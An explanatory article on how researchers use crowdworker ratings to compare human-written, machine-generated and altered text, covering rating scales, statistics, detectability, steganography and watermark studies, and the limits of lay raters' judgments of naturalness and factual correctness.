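# Crowdworker ratings of machine-generated and real text: naturalness, correctness, text length and detectability

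## Why people are asked to rate real and machine-generated text

Researchers who build or study software that produces text often pay people to rate its output alongside text written by humans. The raters score each short text for how natural or how correct it seems, usually without being told where it came from. The researchers then compare the average scores for each kind of text.

The program is now almost always a language model, which works with tokens (words or pieces of words). *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the text is complete. After "she poured the coffee into her", the words "cup"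 and "mug" would get high probabilities and "piano" almost none. Generated text is the output of this loop. Altered text is human writing in which software has replaced some of the words. Real text comes from a human source and has not been changed.

The raters are often crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants from Prolific each scored 30 reviews and received £1.50. Some of the reviews were unchanged. In others, people or algorithms had replaced words to mislead a classifier, which is software trained to sort text into categories (here, favourable and unfavourable reviews). Each kind of text in such a comparison is called a condition, so the unchanged reviews are one condition and the reviews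 that an algorithm reworded are another.

Crowdworkers normally answer with a number from 1 to 5, on what researchers call a five-point Likert scale. In *Data-to-text Generation by Splicing Together Nearest Neighbors* (2021), 1 stood for "Not natural-sounding at all" and 3 for "Equal parts natural and unnatural". *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 89 conference papers from 2018 and found that this format was the most common, and that researchers most often asked about fluency and naturalness. The scale can hide differences between texts at either end. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives the example of a rater who has already given the lowest score and then meets a worse text, which cannot be scored any lower. Similarly, two texts can both earn a 5 although one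 of them is better.

A set of scores is usually summarised by its mean and standard deviation. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their count. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores scatter, and is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. If five raters give a text 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2, the mean is 4. The squared distances are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 4, their average is 1.2, and the standard deviation is about 1.1. Five scores of 4 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0. Authors often print the pair as 4.0 ± 1.1. Here 1.1 is the spread of the scores, not the margin of error for the mean, which shrinks as ratings accumulate.

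### Quality, and whether anyone would notice

The older purpose of these ratings is to measure quality. Software can score a generated text by counting the words it shares with a human-written one, but van der Lee and colleagues cite repeated findings that these scores do not track human judgment, and they recommend human evaluation to judge overall quality. Ratings are also cheap to collect. A more informative test would be to give the text to someone who needs it and see whether it helps, for example whether a driver makes better decisions with a generated weather report, but only three of the 89 papers they reviewed did anything like this.

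The other purpose is to find out whether anyone would notice that a machine produced the text. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge should try to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. A researcher can ask raters directly, as Clark, August and colleagues (2021) did in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, with four options that ran from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Many researchers instead ask how natural the text is and infer whether it would pass as human-written. This inference is easy to make because "natural" can mean either well written or written by a person. *Automating Text Naturalness Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2020) uses the second meaning. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) separated the two by asking crowdworkers one question about whether a native speaker could have produced a sentence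 and another about its grammar and fluency.

Researchers working on watermarks and hidden messages wanted evidence that readers don't notice them. A watermark is a signal in a text that lets someone establish later where the text came from, and a reader who spots it may try to remove it. A hidden message has failed as soon as an outsider suspects that it exists. Naturalness scores were easy to get, and Abdelnabi and Fritz (2020), in *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer*, collected them as a proxy for stealth. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *On Information Hiding in Natural Language Systems*, found that some papers asked raters whether a human had written the text and others asked whether it suited its context, which makes the results hard to compare.

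Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, call judging quality and spotting machine text "related (but not identical)" tasks. They differ because a higher score always means better quality, but generated text needs to score the same as real text to go unnoticed, since a higher score distinguishes it as much as a lower one. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers rated machine-made poems higher than human ones for rhythm and beauty, but identified the author correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. A reader who knew about that preference could have used it to help identify the machine-made poems.

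Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found that inexperienced readers took correct grammar as a sign of a human author. Experienced readers knew that people make more grammatical errors than current models do. So flawless grammar can raise a text's quality score and also lead experienced readers to suspect that a machine wrote it.

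### Why real texts go into the same batch

A mean rating of 4.5 out of 5 means little without ratings of real text to compare it with. Abdelnabi and Fritz had six judges rate sentences from 0 to 5, including unwatermarked sentences from the original dataset. These real sentences averaged 4.65 ± 0.62, so if the judges gave whole numbers, some real sentences must have got a 3 or lower. Abdelnabi and Fritz had expected that the originals might not get the top score, because the dataset contained processing marks that could confuse a reader. Sentences with their watermark averaged 4.5, which is 0.5 below the top of the scale but only 0.15 below the real sentences. An older method that substitutes synonyms averaged 3.42, well below both.

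Some real texts get low ratings because they are badly written. Clark and colleagues, for example, took their human stories from a Reddit forum whose posts nobody had filtered for quality. Ratings also depend on how severe the rater is. One person may give a 5 only to prose they admire, while another gives it to anything without a mistake. When real and generated texts appear in one batch, in random order, the same raters score both, so their severity or leniency shifts both averages in the same direction. That can't be assumed when the scores come from two separate studies. Clark and colleagues note that when real texts are left out, raters still compare generated text with their own knowledge of how people write, and this unrecorded standard varies from rater to rater.

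Comparing ratings of real and machine-generated text requires more than a handful of real texts. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments from 1,054 participants, who placed each fragment on a slider between "certainly machine" and "certainly human". The average ratings for human and machine fragments did not differ significantly, and Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably tell them apart. But about 98% of the fragments came from language models, since the study's main aim was to compare the models with one another. If participants saw the fragments in those proportions, only about 50 judgments were of real text, and the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

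The choice of reference text also determines which of the two purposes a comparison can serve. Google DeepMind (2024) described the watermark in its Gemini chatbot as imperceptible and harmless to quality. To check the effect on quality, Dathathri and colleagues compared watermarked answers with unwatermarked answers from an equivalent model. Over roughly 20 million responses, the rates at which users clicked "thumbs up" differed by 0.01%. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions, raters comparing the two versions side by side showed no significant preference. These results are good evidence that the watermark does not reduce quality. They cannot show whether readers could tell the answers from human writing, because a language model produced both versions.

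### Who is looking

Detectability is how well a given observer can tell machine-generated texts from real ones. It depends on the observer because one person can easily spot machine-generated texts that another mistakes for real. The usual test mixes real and machine-generated texts in equal numbers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

Clark and colleagues recruited 780 workers on Mechanical Turk to judge whether single texts were written by a person or a machine. Those who saw passages by GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, were right 49.9% of the time. In the study by Russell and colleagues, four people who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the generated articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the real ones. Five people who often used such models for writing flagged 93% of the generated articles and 3 or 4% of the real ones, and their majority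 vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. Professional standing seems to help much less than frequent use of these models. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) lists a study of 63 university lecturers who recognised 57% of machine-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones.

Ratings of single texts miss defects that appear only when someone reads many texts from the same source. If a model answered every request for a hotel review with the same excellent paragraph, a crowdworker who saw it once could fairly give it a 5, but anyone who saw it twice would notice the repetition. *Neural Language Generation* (2020) notes that raters see only a few samples, which is enough to judge quality but not variety. Researchers can show raters a whole set of texts at once, but *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reports that crowdworkers struggle with sets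 of more than ten.

Classifiers can detect machine-generated text from word frequencies that readers don't notice. Ippolito and colleagues had GPT-2, a model from 2019, choose each token from only the 40 most likely. This prevents odd word choices, so people correctly judged whether a text was machine-generated only 64% of the time. It also makes common words too common, so a classifier was right 88% of the time. Under a looser setting, people's accuracy rose to 77% and the classifier's fell to 81%. Automated detection has since become far better. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave general-purpose language models one document at a time and a plain instruction to judge who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully generated documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. The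 documents averaged about 750 words, so the result does not directly apply to the single sentences that raters often score.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, defined a measure for the best observer there could be. Draw a text that is equally likely to be real or generated, let that observer guess, and double the error rate:

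L* = 2 × (lowest possible error rate)

If real and generated texts follow the same distribution, even the best possible observer is wrong half the time, and L* is 1. If the two distributions don't overlap, that observer makes no errors, and L* is 0. The best possible observer isn't available in practice, but every actual observer errs at least as often. So if one observer can tell the texts apart, they are detectable, but if that observer fails, another might still succeed.

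Hashimoto and colleagues had 20 crowdworkers score how typical each of 100 real and 100 generated news headlines was, from 1 to 5. When the model was set to favour its likeliest words, a classifier that used only the average scores to tell real headlines from generated ones was wrong 46% of the time, close to guessing. When it also used the probability the model assigned to each headline, normalised for length, it was wrong 13% of the time. An ordinary reader wouldn't have that probability, but the company that runs the model would.

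In a rating study, the researcher selects texts for each condition, raters score them on a scale, and the researcher compares the scores and draws a conclusion about quality or detection. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, object that people tend to treat this process as a black box that produces a number, although a mistake at any stage affects the result. Messy real texts lower the reference score, and inattentive raters can obscure a difference that exists. A conclusion about detection requires one more inference than a conclusion about quality, because the researcher must infer from these raters' scores what another observer could spot.

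## A 2021 study of ratings, text length and machine detection

Ueoka, Murawaki and Kurohashi (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model*, compared two ways of producing text that carries a hidden message. They paid crowdworkers to rate the texts, trained a classifier to detect them, and noticed that the crowdworkers preferred short texts. The language models they used are long out of date, so the figures are now only of historical interest. The study is still a useful example because researchers in this field seldom collect ratings. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), including Murawaki, tabulated the evaluation methods in 95 papers on generated text with hidden messages in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, and found that most still had no human evaluation.

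### The texts and the rating task

The altered texts began as paragraphs from CC-100, a large collection of writing from the web. BERT, a language model from Google, replaced some words with others that fitted the sentence but were not always synonyms. GPT-2 wrote the generated texts by continuing from the first three sentences of a web paragraph. Ueoka and colleagues had GPT-2 complete its last sentence, which probably helped its ratings. According to Yan and colleagues, researchers usually end the text as soon as it holds the whole message, which makes it obviously unnatural. The real texts were unchanged passages of similar length from the same collection.

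The team first used news articles as the real texts but dropped them because the classifier could tell them from the generated texts far too easily. They presumed that this was due to subject and style, since GPT-2 was trained on web pages, so a classifier could score well by recognising news. Taking the real texts from the web as well made that shortcut less useful.

The rating task ran on Mechanical Turk and followed the design of Abdelnabi and Fritz. Each task contained five texts in random order, with altered, generated and real texts mixed. Workers gave each text a single score from 1 to 5 for understandability, naturalness and grammar. If a worker failed a simple attention check, the team discarded that task. Workers earned $0.30 per assignment, or six cents a text.

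Ziegler, Deng and Rush, who invented the GPT-2 method, asked raters a different question in *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2019). They showed workers the start of a news article and asked whether a given sentence was likely to come next, yes or no. They told the workers to consider whether the sentence made sense in the article, whether its facts were right and whether it was grammatical. The 2021 scale doesn't mention context or facts, so a fluent but false text could score a 5. One altered text in the 2021 study changed Geneva University to Basel University and averaged a perfect 5.0. Basel does have a university, but Ueoka and colleagues concede that replacing names is prone to factual errors.

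### What the crowdworkers preferred

The real texts averaged 4.54 ± 0.78, the generated texts 4.43 ± 0.89 and the altered texts 4.32 ± 0.97. Ueoka and colleagues call the averages for both methods "almost equal" to that of the real texts. The differences are small compared with the spread of the scores, but the team does not report how many ratings the averages are based on, so it is unclear whether the differences are due to chance.

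If every rating were independent, the gap of 0.22 between altered and real texts would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level with roughly 125 ratings of each kind of text. The gap of 0.11 between generated and real texts would require about 450, and the gap of 0.11 between altered and generated texts, whose scores vary more, about 550. Several workers scored the same text, and their scores probably tended to agree, which would raise these numbers. So the altered texts may well have scored below the real ones, but the order of the two machine methods is much less certain.

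Later researchers have reported more about their ratings. In *TI-StegoAlign* (2026), a study of the same kind of text, ten people each rated 50 texts per method from each dataset. The researchers also measured how far the raters agreed and used a statistical model that allowed for severe raters and difficult texts.

 The researchers also measured how far the raters agreed, and their statistical model allowed for severe raters and for difficult texts.

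The standard deviations in the 2021 study are large enough that some texts of every kind must have received a 3 or lower, as with Abdelnabi and Fritz's real sentences. Ratings of the altered texts varied most, as one would expect if most of these texts read well and a few read very badly.

Ueoka and colleagues print one of the failures, a sentence about local charges in Ireland with an average rating of 2.8. BERT had turned "negative political feedback" into "negative negative feedback", and the team blames the low score on the repetition. That may be right, but BERT also changed three other words in the sentence. "Increase that charge" became "file that charge", which makes little sense there, and "compliance" became "opposition", which more or less reverses the point. The original sentence was also clumsy. To show that the repetition caused the low score, the team would have needed ratings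 of the original and of a version with only the repetition repaired, but they report neither.

They also suggest that altered texts scored below generated ones because an altered text keeps the flaws of the web paragraph it came from, while GPT-2 was trained on a more carefully filtered collection. This could explain the gap between the two methods, but not why altered texts scored below real ones, since the real texts came from the same unpolished source and had the highest average.

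### The preference for shorter texts

Ueoka and colleagues observed that raters "strongly favored shorter texts". To check, they ran a linear regression, which fits a straight line to the scores:

rating = a + b × number of words

The slope, b, is the average change in rating for each extra word. It was negative, with p below 0.001, meaning that if length and rating were unrelated, a slope this far from zero would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 repetitions of the study.

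The team doesn't report the value of b, and it can't be determined from the p-value alone, because p depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With 100 ratings, word count would have to account for about 10% of the variation in scores to reach p = 0.001. With 1,000 ratings, about 1% would be enough. If the slope were −0.01, 20 extra words would lower a text's score by 0.2 points, nearly the whole gap between altered and real texts. If it were −0.001, they would lower the score by 0.02 points, too little to matter. The published results are compatible with both slopes.

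It is also unclear whether the regression separated the three conditions. An altered text needs many more words than a generated one to carry the same message, so without any adjustment the altered texts would be longer. If they were also worse because of their odd word choices, a single line through all the scores would slope downwards even if length made no difference within any one condition. Fitting the line to the real texts alone would have avoided this, as would running the regression after equalising the lengths, but the team doesn't say whether its ratings came from before or after that step. They call the preference a bias, although a regression on word count alone establishes only a length effect.

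To fix this, they adjusted both methods until the texts were of comparable length, partly by changing the size of the hidden message. Each altered text carried 6 bits (binary digits) and each generated text 45. They report a rate of about 0.2 bits per word for altered text, so 6 bits take about 30 words, and the two altered texts they print are 34 and 31 words long. They give no average lengths, so readers can't check how close the match was.

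Matching the lengths was reasonable because raters marked longer texts down, but it means the ratings compare the two methods only for texts of equal length. A sender would also want to know how they compare for the same hidden message. To hide 45 bits, a sender could use one generated text, or seven or eight altered texts of that length, each giving a reader another chance to notice something like "negative negative feedback". The altered texts would probably have been rated worse in that comparison, since together they would have been far longer.

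### The classifier and the opposite ranking

For each method, Ueoka and colleagues trained a separate classifier on 8,000 paragraphs, half of them real, and tested it on 1,000 others. Accuracy was 58.6% for the altered texts and 81.9% for the generated ones. They describe the altered texts as "nearly indistinguishable" from real ones, which is a little generous. With 1,000 test paragraphs, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the classifier clearly did better than chance.

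The crowdworkers gave generated text the higher scores, but the classifier detected it much more easily. This fits the split that Ippolito and colleagues found between people and software. A doubled word is easy for a reader to notice, but a human author wrote most of the words around it. In a generated text, every word came from the model, so statistical traces can build up throughout a passage that reads well.

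The comparison has a weakness, however. The crowdworkers and the classifier did not judge the same texts:

| | Texts that crowdworkers rated | Texts that the classifier judged |
|---|---|---|
| Message in each altered text | 6 bits | 32 bits |
| Message in each generated text | 45 bits | 32 bits |
| Words open to replacement in altered texts | up to 1 in 4 | up to 1 in 3 |
| GPT-2's temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |
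| Length | similar for both methods | altered texts much longer |
| Result for altered texts | mean rating 4.32 | 58.6% accuracy |
| Result for generated texts | mean rating 4.43 | 81.9% accuracy |

The temperature setting controls how strongly the model favours its most likely words. At 1.0, GPT-2 samples words using its unadjusted probabilities, and at 0.7 it picks likely words more often. For both methods, the crowdworkers therefore saw text generated with settings that favoured likely words more strongly than those used for the classifier's text.

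By the team's figures for bits per word, a 32-bit message takes nearly 160 words of altered text and about 19 of generated text. Ippolito and colleagues found that longer excerpts are easier for both people and software to detect. The classifier therefore had more evidence in the altered texts but still did worse on them. At equal lengths, its ranking would probably have been the same, with a wider gap. It could not have used length itself as a clue, because the real texts in each test were about as long as the machine-made ones.

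The difference in settings between the classifier test and the crowdworker ratings is a more serious worry, since it could in principle have produced the reversal. Zheng and Wu (2022), in *Autoregressive Linguistic Steganography Based on BERT and Consistency Coding*, repeated the classifier test on text from the same web collection, using settings that included those of the rated texts. Their classifier was right 54.0% of the time on altered texts with up to one word in four replaced, and 89.7% on GPT-2's texts at a temperature of 0.7. The altered texts were therefore still harder for software to detect at the settings the crowdworkers had seen. However, Ueoka and colleagues report no ratings at the settings they used for the classifier. GPT-2 makes riskier word choices at a temperature of 1.0, and crowdworkers might have liked those texts less than the altered ones.

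The figure of 58.6% also depends on the choice of classifier. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Xiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the 2021 altering method and tested it with three other classifiers, all designed to find hidden messages, which were right 69.4%, 60.5% and 68.2% of the time. The test sentences were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. A plausible reason for the low 2021 result is that the team built its classifier from the same BERT model that chose the replacement words, which were by design words to which BERT assigned a high probability. Zheng and Wu also used BERT for both jobs and got a low figure.

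Xiang and colleagues also ran their three classifiers on text from two newer generation methods, and none was right more than 56.5% of the time. The 2021 ranking is therefore specific to the two methods it compared, and doesn't show that altered text in general is harder for software to detect than generated text.

Ueoka and colleagues call their crowdworkers "human adversaries", although the rating scale did not cover who or what had written the texts.

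## How the scale defines naturalness and correctness

A crowdworker who scores a text from 1 to 5 needs to know what each number stands for. Ueoka and colleagues adapted their descriptions from Abdelnabi and Fritz, who had written six of them for a scale from 0 to 5. To get five levels, they dropped one description and renumbered the two below it. In paraphrase, the levels are:

| Score from 0 to 5 | Score from 1 to 5 | Description |
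|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Understandable, natural, and correct in grammar and structure |
| 4 | 4 | Understandable, with small mistakes |
| 3 | 3 | Understandable on the whole, but unclear in places |
| 2 | none | Roughly understandable, but mostly unclear |
| 1 | 2 | Mostly impossible to understand, though the main ideas come through |
| 0 | 1 | Impossible to understand, unnatural, and without any recognisable main idea |

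A 4 therefore means the same in both studies, but the lower numbers don't match. A text that conveys only its main ideas gets a 1 on the older scale and a 2 on the newer one. The newer scale has no level for a mostly unclear text, so a rater must choose between 3 and 2. Because bad texts score higher on the newer scale and no text scores lower, the same set of texts would have a somewhat higher average on it.

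The steps between ratings are also uneven, although an average counts each one as one point. A single typing error can separate a 5 from a 4, while on the newer scale, a text with some unclear parts gets a 3 and one that a reader mostly can't follow gets a 2.

### What the six judges scored

Abdelnabi and Fritz gave their six judges a random mix of sentences that never included both the original and the synonym-replaced version of the same sentence. The synonym-replaced sentences had by far the lowest average score, and their scores varied most, with a standard deviation of 1.16 against 0.76 for the watermarked sentences.

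The judges disagreed about where ordinary writing belongs on the scale. One gave the real sentences an average of 4.86 and another only 3.98. A third judge gave the synonym sentences 4.03, higher than the strictest judge's average for the real ones. The judges agreed much more on the order, and all six put the synonym sentences last. Five scored the real sentences above the watermarked ones, by between 0.10 and 0.34 points, and the sixth gave both the same average. If the watermark made no difference, the five judges who scored them differently would all favor the same set about once in 16 studies, so the small gap is probably real, though this is far from proof.

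The two methods also damaged sentences in different ways. In the printed examples, the watermark often changed a small word, so that "knowledge of the site" became "knowledge by the site". A reader notices the slip but still understands the sentence. The older method looked up synonyms without regard to context and turned "easy to obtain guns" into "soft to obtain artillery", which is grammatical but very odd and has a different meaning. The judges had to express both kinds of damage as a distance from 5. Their scores show that synonym replacement did more harm, but a reader can't tell from the averages alone what kind of harm it was.

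### One number for several qualities

To get a 5, a text must be understandable, natural and grammatical. The only other level that mentions naturalness is the lowest, whose description includes both "unnatural" and "not understandable". The levels in between describe mistakes and clarity. The scale has no level for a text that is clear and grammatical but unnatural.

Take two invented sentences:

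- The bakery opens at seven and sells fresh bread to the nearest people.
- The bakery opens at seven and sells fresh bred to local people.

The sentence with "bred" is easy to score as a 4 because it is clear and has one small mistake. The sentence about "the nearest people" is harder. A rater who looks mainly for grammatical errors will find none and may give it a 5. Another may count the odd phrase as a small mistake and give it a 4, and a third may wonder whom the bakery serves and give it a 3. The three scores average 4, the same as for the misspelt sentence.

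Giving the two sentences the same score may be acceptable in a study that only measures text quality. It is a bigger problem in a study of detection, because sentences with the same score can contain opposite clues about who wrote them. An experienced reader may take "bred" as a sign of a human author, while "the nearest people" looks more like software replaced a word.

A perfect score of 5 is easier to interpret than a lower one, because a rater who follows the descriptions gives a 5 only after finding no faults of any kind. A lower score doesn't show which quality was lacking.

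### Correct grammar and correct facts

"Correct" on this scale refers to grammar and structure, not truth. The yes/no question in *Neural Linguistic Steganography* covered facts, grammar and fit with the news article. Ziegler, Deng and Rush collected 80 sentences from each of 11 sources. Ten were settings of three generation methods, and the eleventh was the real next sentences from the articles.

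One of the articles reported the death of the US gun control campaigner Sarah Brady. The generated continuation stated that the Brady Act bans handguns with magazines of more than ten rounds, but the Act introduced background checks on buyers. Although the sentence reads well enough to get a high score on Abdelnabi and Fritz's scale, a worker who knew the law should have answered no. This question also mixes criteria, because a "no" could mean that the sentence was false, ungrammatical or out of place.

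The team also measured how far each method's word choices departed from those of GPT-2, which all three methods used. The measure is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single choice of word, it is

D = sum over all words of q × log₂(q / p)

where p is the probability that the language model gives a word and q is the probability that the method writes it. If the two always match, D is 0. Suppose GPT-2 would continue a sentence with "cup" 60% of the time and "mug" 40%, but a method writes each of them half the time. Then D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4), or about 0.03. Either word reads perfectly well, so a worker who sees one sentence has nothing to object to. Someone with thousands of sentences could notice that "mug" comes up too often.

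Of the methods tested in the study, workers most often accepted sentences from an existing one, although its text was statistically further from GPT-2's own than text from the team's new method. Its lead in acceptance was not significant, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that readers' judgments differ from statistical similarity. The new method's results at different temperatures are stronger evidence. Its text was closest to GPT-2's at a temperature of 1.0, but workers accepted it about as often as real sentences only at 0.4, where the software strongly favours likely words. With 80 sentences from each source, the true acceptance rates for this text and real sentences could still differ by around 15 percentage points.

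The divergence measures distance from GPT-2's text. The team describes the text readers preferred as statistically different from natural text, but could not directly measure its distance from human writing. A classifier trained to tell the generated sentences from human ones might have ranked the methods differently.

Shen, Ji and Han (2020), in *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding*, asked workers almost the same question, using 100 news articles. The workers accepted 51% of the sentences generated by their new method, compared with only 67% of the real next sentences. Shen and colleagues found from the workers' comments that most rejections of the generated sentences were for factual errors. Workers could not have recorded those objections on a scale that covered only clarity and grammar.

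It is less certain that the workers found real errors. Some of the "factual errors" may have been claims that merely surprised them. The workers saw three sentences of an article, which is enough to catch a contradiction or an absurd claim but seldom enough to establish that a date or a name is wrong. They also rejected a third of the sentences that journalists had written.

### Scoring each quality separately

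Researchers can avoid some of this mixing by asking about one quality at a time. In *Data-to-text Generation by Splicing Together Nearest Neighbors*, workers saw a table of data, such as a restaurant's name, location and customer rating, and a short description that software had written from it. They separately rated, from 1 to 5, how natural the description was, how faithful it was to the table, and how much of the table's information it covered. A fluent description with one wrong detail could then get a 5 for naturalness and a 4 for faithfulness.

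Faithfulness only requires that the text match the table, so a faithful description of a wrong table is false. But faithfulness is much easier to judge than truth, because the worker can compare the text with the table without outside knowledge.

Workers gave similar answers to the three questions. Each worker scored descriptions from all three programs on all three questions. For the restaurant texts, the nine averages were between 3.75 and 3.97. No two programs differed significantly on any question, either for the restaurant texts or for the short biographies that made up the second set.

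The researchers then checked 50 biographies from each of two programs and found 15 errors in the first program's and 6 in the second's. Crowdworkers had also rated the first program lower for faithfulness, by about 0.23 points, but with 45 biographies per program and three workers for each, the difference was not significant.

What psychologists call the halo effect can distort these ratings. It is the tendency to let a general impression, or one conspicuous quality, influence the scores for other qualities. A worker who has just given a smooth biography a 5 for naturalness may give it a 5 for faithfulness after only a glance at the table. The two scores then look like separate measurements but largely reflect a single impression. A halo effect would produce similar averages like those for the restaurant texts, but so would three equally good programs, and the averages alone can't distinguish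 between these explanations.

Using different workers for each quality makes a halo effect less likely, because no one can carry a score over from one question to the other. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, 120 people scored how natural the film reviews were, another 120 scored how favourable they were, and software counted the grammatical errors. Raters still read the whole text, so clumsy wording can influence their judgment of something else. The design is also more expensive. At £1.50 each, 240 participants cost £360, twice as much as one group answering both questions for the same fee.

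Because the study measured grammar and naturalness separately, it is possible to see how closely they are related. The reviews had been through five kinds of rewording, one by people and four by algorithms:

| Who or what replaced the words | Extra grammatical errors per review | Drop in naturalness, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| People | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Genetic | 0.3 | 0.32 |
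| TextFooler | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| BAE | 4.2 | 0.89 |

The methods rank in nearly the same order in both columns, so grammar and naturalness are evidently related. But naturalness did not fall in proportion to the number of errors added. BAE, which uses BERT to choose the new words, added more than four times as many errors as TextFooler but reduced naturalness only slightly more. These numbers are rough. The software flagged about 11 errors in the average unaltered review, which suggests that it counted a lot of informal writing as wrong. The naturalness figures also exclude reviews whose rewording changed the opinion they expressed, while the error counts include them.

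Instructions can also help raters judge each quality separately. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) contains instructions for comparing the fluency of two texts. The long list of things to ignore includes false or unsupported claims, a casual tone, answers that miss the point, and length. Stray symbols and broken formatting count against a text because they interrupt reading. The instructions are for a language model judge, but most would suit human raters. People may find them harder to follow, because someone who has noticed an obvious falsehood can't easily set it aside.

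If researchers average the separate scores into one, they lose the distinction the scores were meant to capture. A text with a 5 for fluency and a 3 for faithfulness then gets the same average as a text with a 3 for fluency and a 5 for faithfulness.

### Whether lay raters can judge facts

Researchers who care whether the text is true could add a question about it, but people without specialist knowledge often can't answer it unless they can look things up.

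Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants evaluated answers to medical questions. Doctors wrote some of the answers and a language model wrote the rest, which physicians had classified as high or low in accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the model's high-accuracy answers as more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and its low-accuracy answers about the same as the doctors'.

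*But it sounded confident*, a study of how people judge medical advice from chatbots, found fairly strong agreement among participants about the accurate answers. Their reactions to the inaccurate answers varied by scenario, from a lot of scepticism to considerable agreement. An average score for factual correctness therefore depends heavily on which errors are in the sample.

Fluent writing probably makes false claims harder to notice. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) draws on psychological research since 1999 showing that when a statement is easy to process, readers often take that as a sign that it is true. It argues that people still trust fluent text as though it took effort to write, even though a language model can now produce it with almost none.

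Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment that measured a similar effect in laypeople making diagnoses with the help of a language model's explanations. Their accuracy rose by about 13% when the model was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady even when the model was wrong. The participants may have been deferring to the AI as well as responding to its prose, so the figures don't isolate the effect of fluency. A crowdworker who doesn't know where a text came from has less reason to defer to it, so the effect on ordinary ratings could be smaller.

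Training helps, but it doesn't make factual errors easy to agree on. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators, described as a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert, compared 70 pairs of answers to questions about medicines, one from a physician and one from a chatbot. They almost always agreed on which answer was better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their alpha was only 0.486 on whether an answer contained false information, so people can evidently be quite sure which of two texts is better without having identified what is wrong with either. The beginner found errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%.

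Raters who can check a text against a source, such as the data tables, don't need outside knowledge, but they still need to be careful. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) had annotators mark the exact words that were wrong, a stricter task than in most rating studies. When the researchers checked 108 of the human annotations, they judged only 45.3% of them correct, and concluded that the quality of crowdworkers' annotations varies even after a qualification test. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on judgments of summaries and concludes that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with subjective judgment. Judging a single sentence next to a small table is much easier, so this doesn't rule out the simpler designs.

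How much these weaknesses matter depends on the purpose of the ratings. Laypeople's factual scores are misleading in a study of quality, because a well-written falsehood can score as highly as the truth. If the purpose is to find out whether ordinary readers would become suspicious, their impression is what counts, even when it is mistaken, because a false claim that none of them notices won't make them suspicious. But a lawyer who specialises in firearms would still question the sentence about the Brady Act, however smoothly it read.

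## Who the raters are and how careless answers are caught

A crowdworker's rating of a text is useful only if they have read it, and the rating alone doesn't show whether they did. Researchers therefore restrict who may take part and add checks to catch careless answers.

The damage from careless ratings is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that a share c of the ratings comes from people who didn't read the texts, and that their scores have the same average for every condition. Then

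observed difference = (1 − c) × true difference

If attentive readers would rate real texts half a point above altered ones, and 40% of the ratings are careless, the study will find a difference of about 0.3 points. This makes it harder to show that one method beats another. It is a more serious problem in a study meant to show that nobody notices a watermark, because careless raters make that result more likely.

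### Recruitment, pay and entry rules

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 53 had used Prolific and 47 Mechanical Turk. On Mechanical Turk, a researcher posted a task at a fixed price, any worker who met the entry rules could accept it, and the researcher approved or rejected the result. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) describes the work as usually underpaid, though many people, including Kauffman, relied on it as a full-time job. The platform closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to a notice from Amazon Mechanical Turk (2026), so researchers can no longer repeat older Mechanical Turk studies with the same pool of workers.

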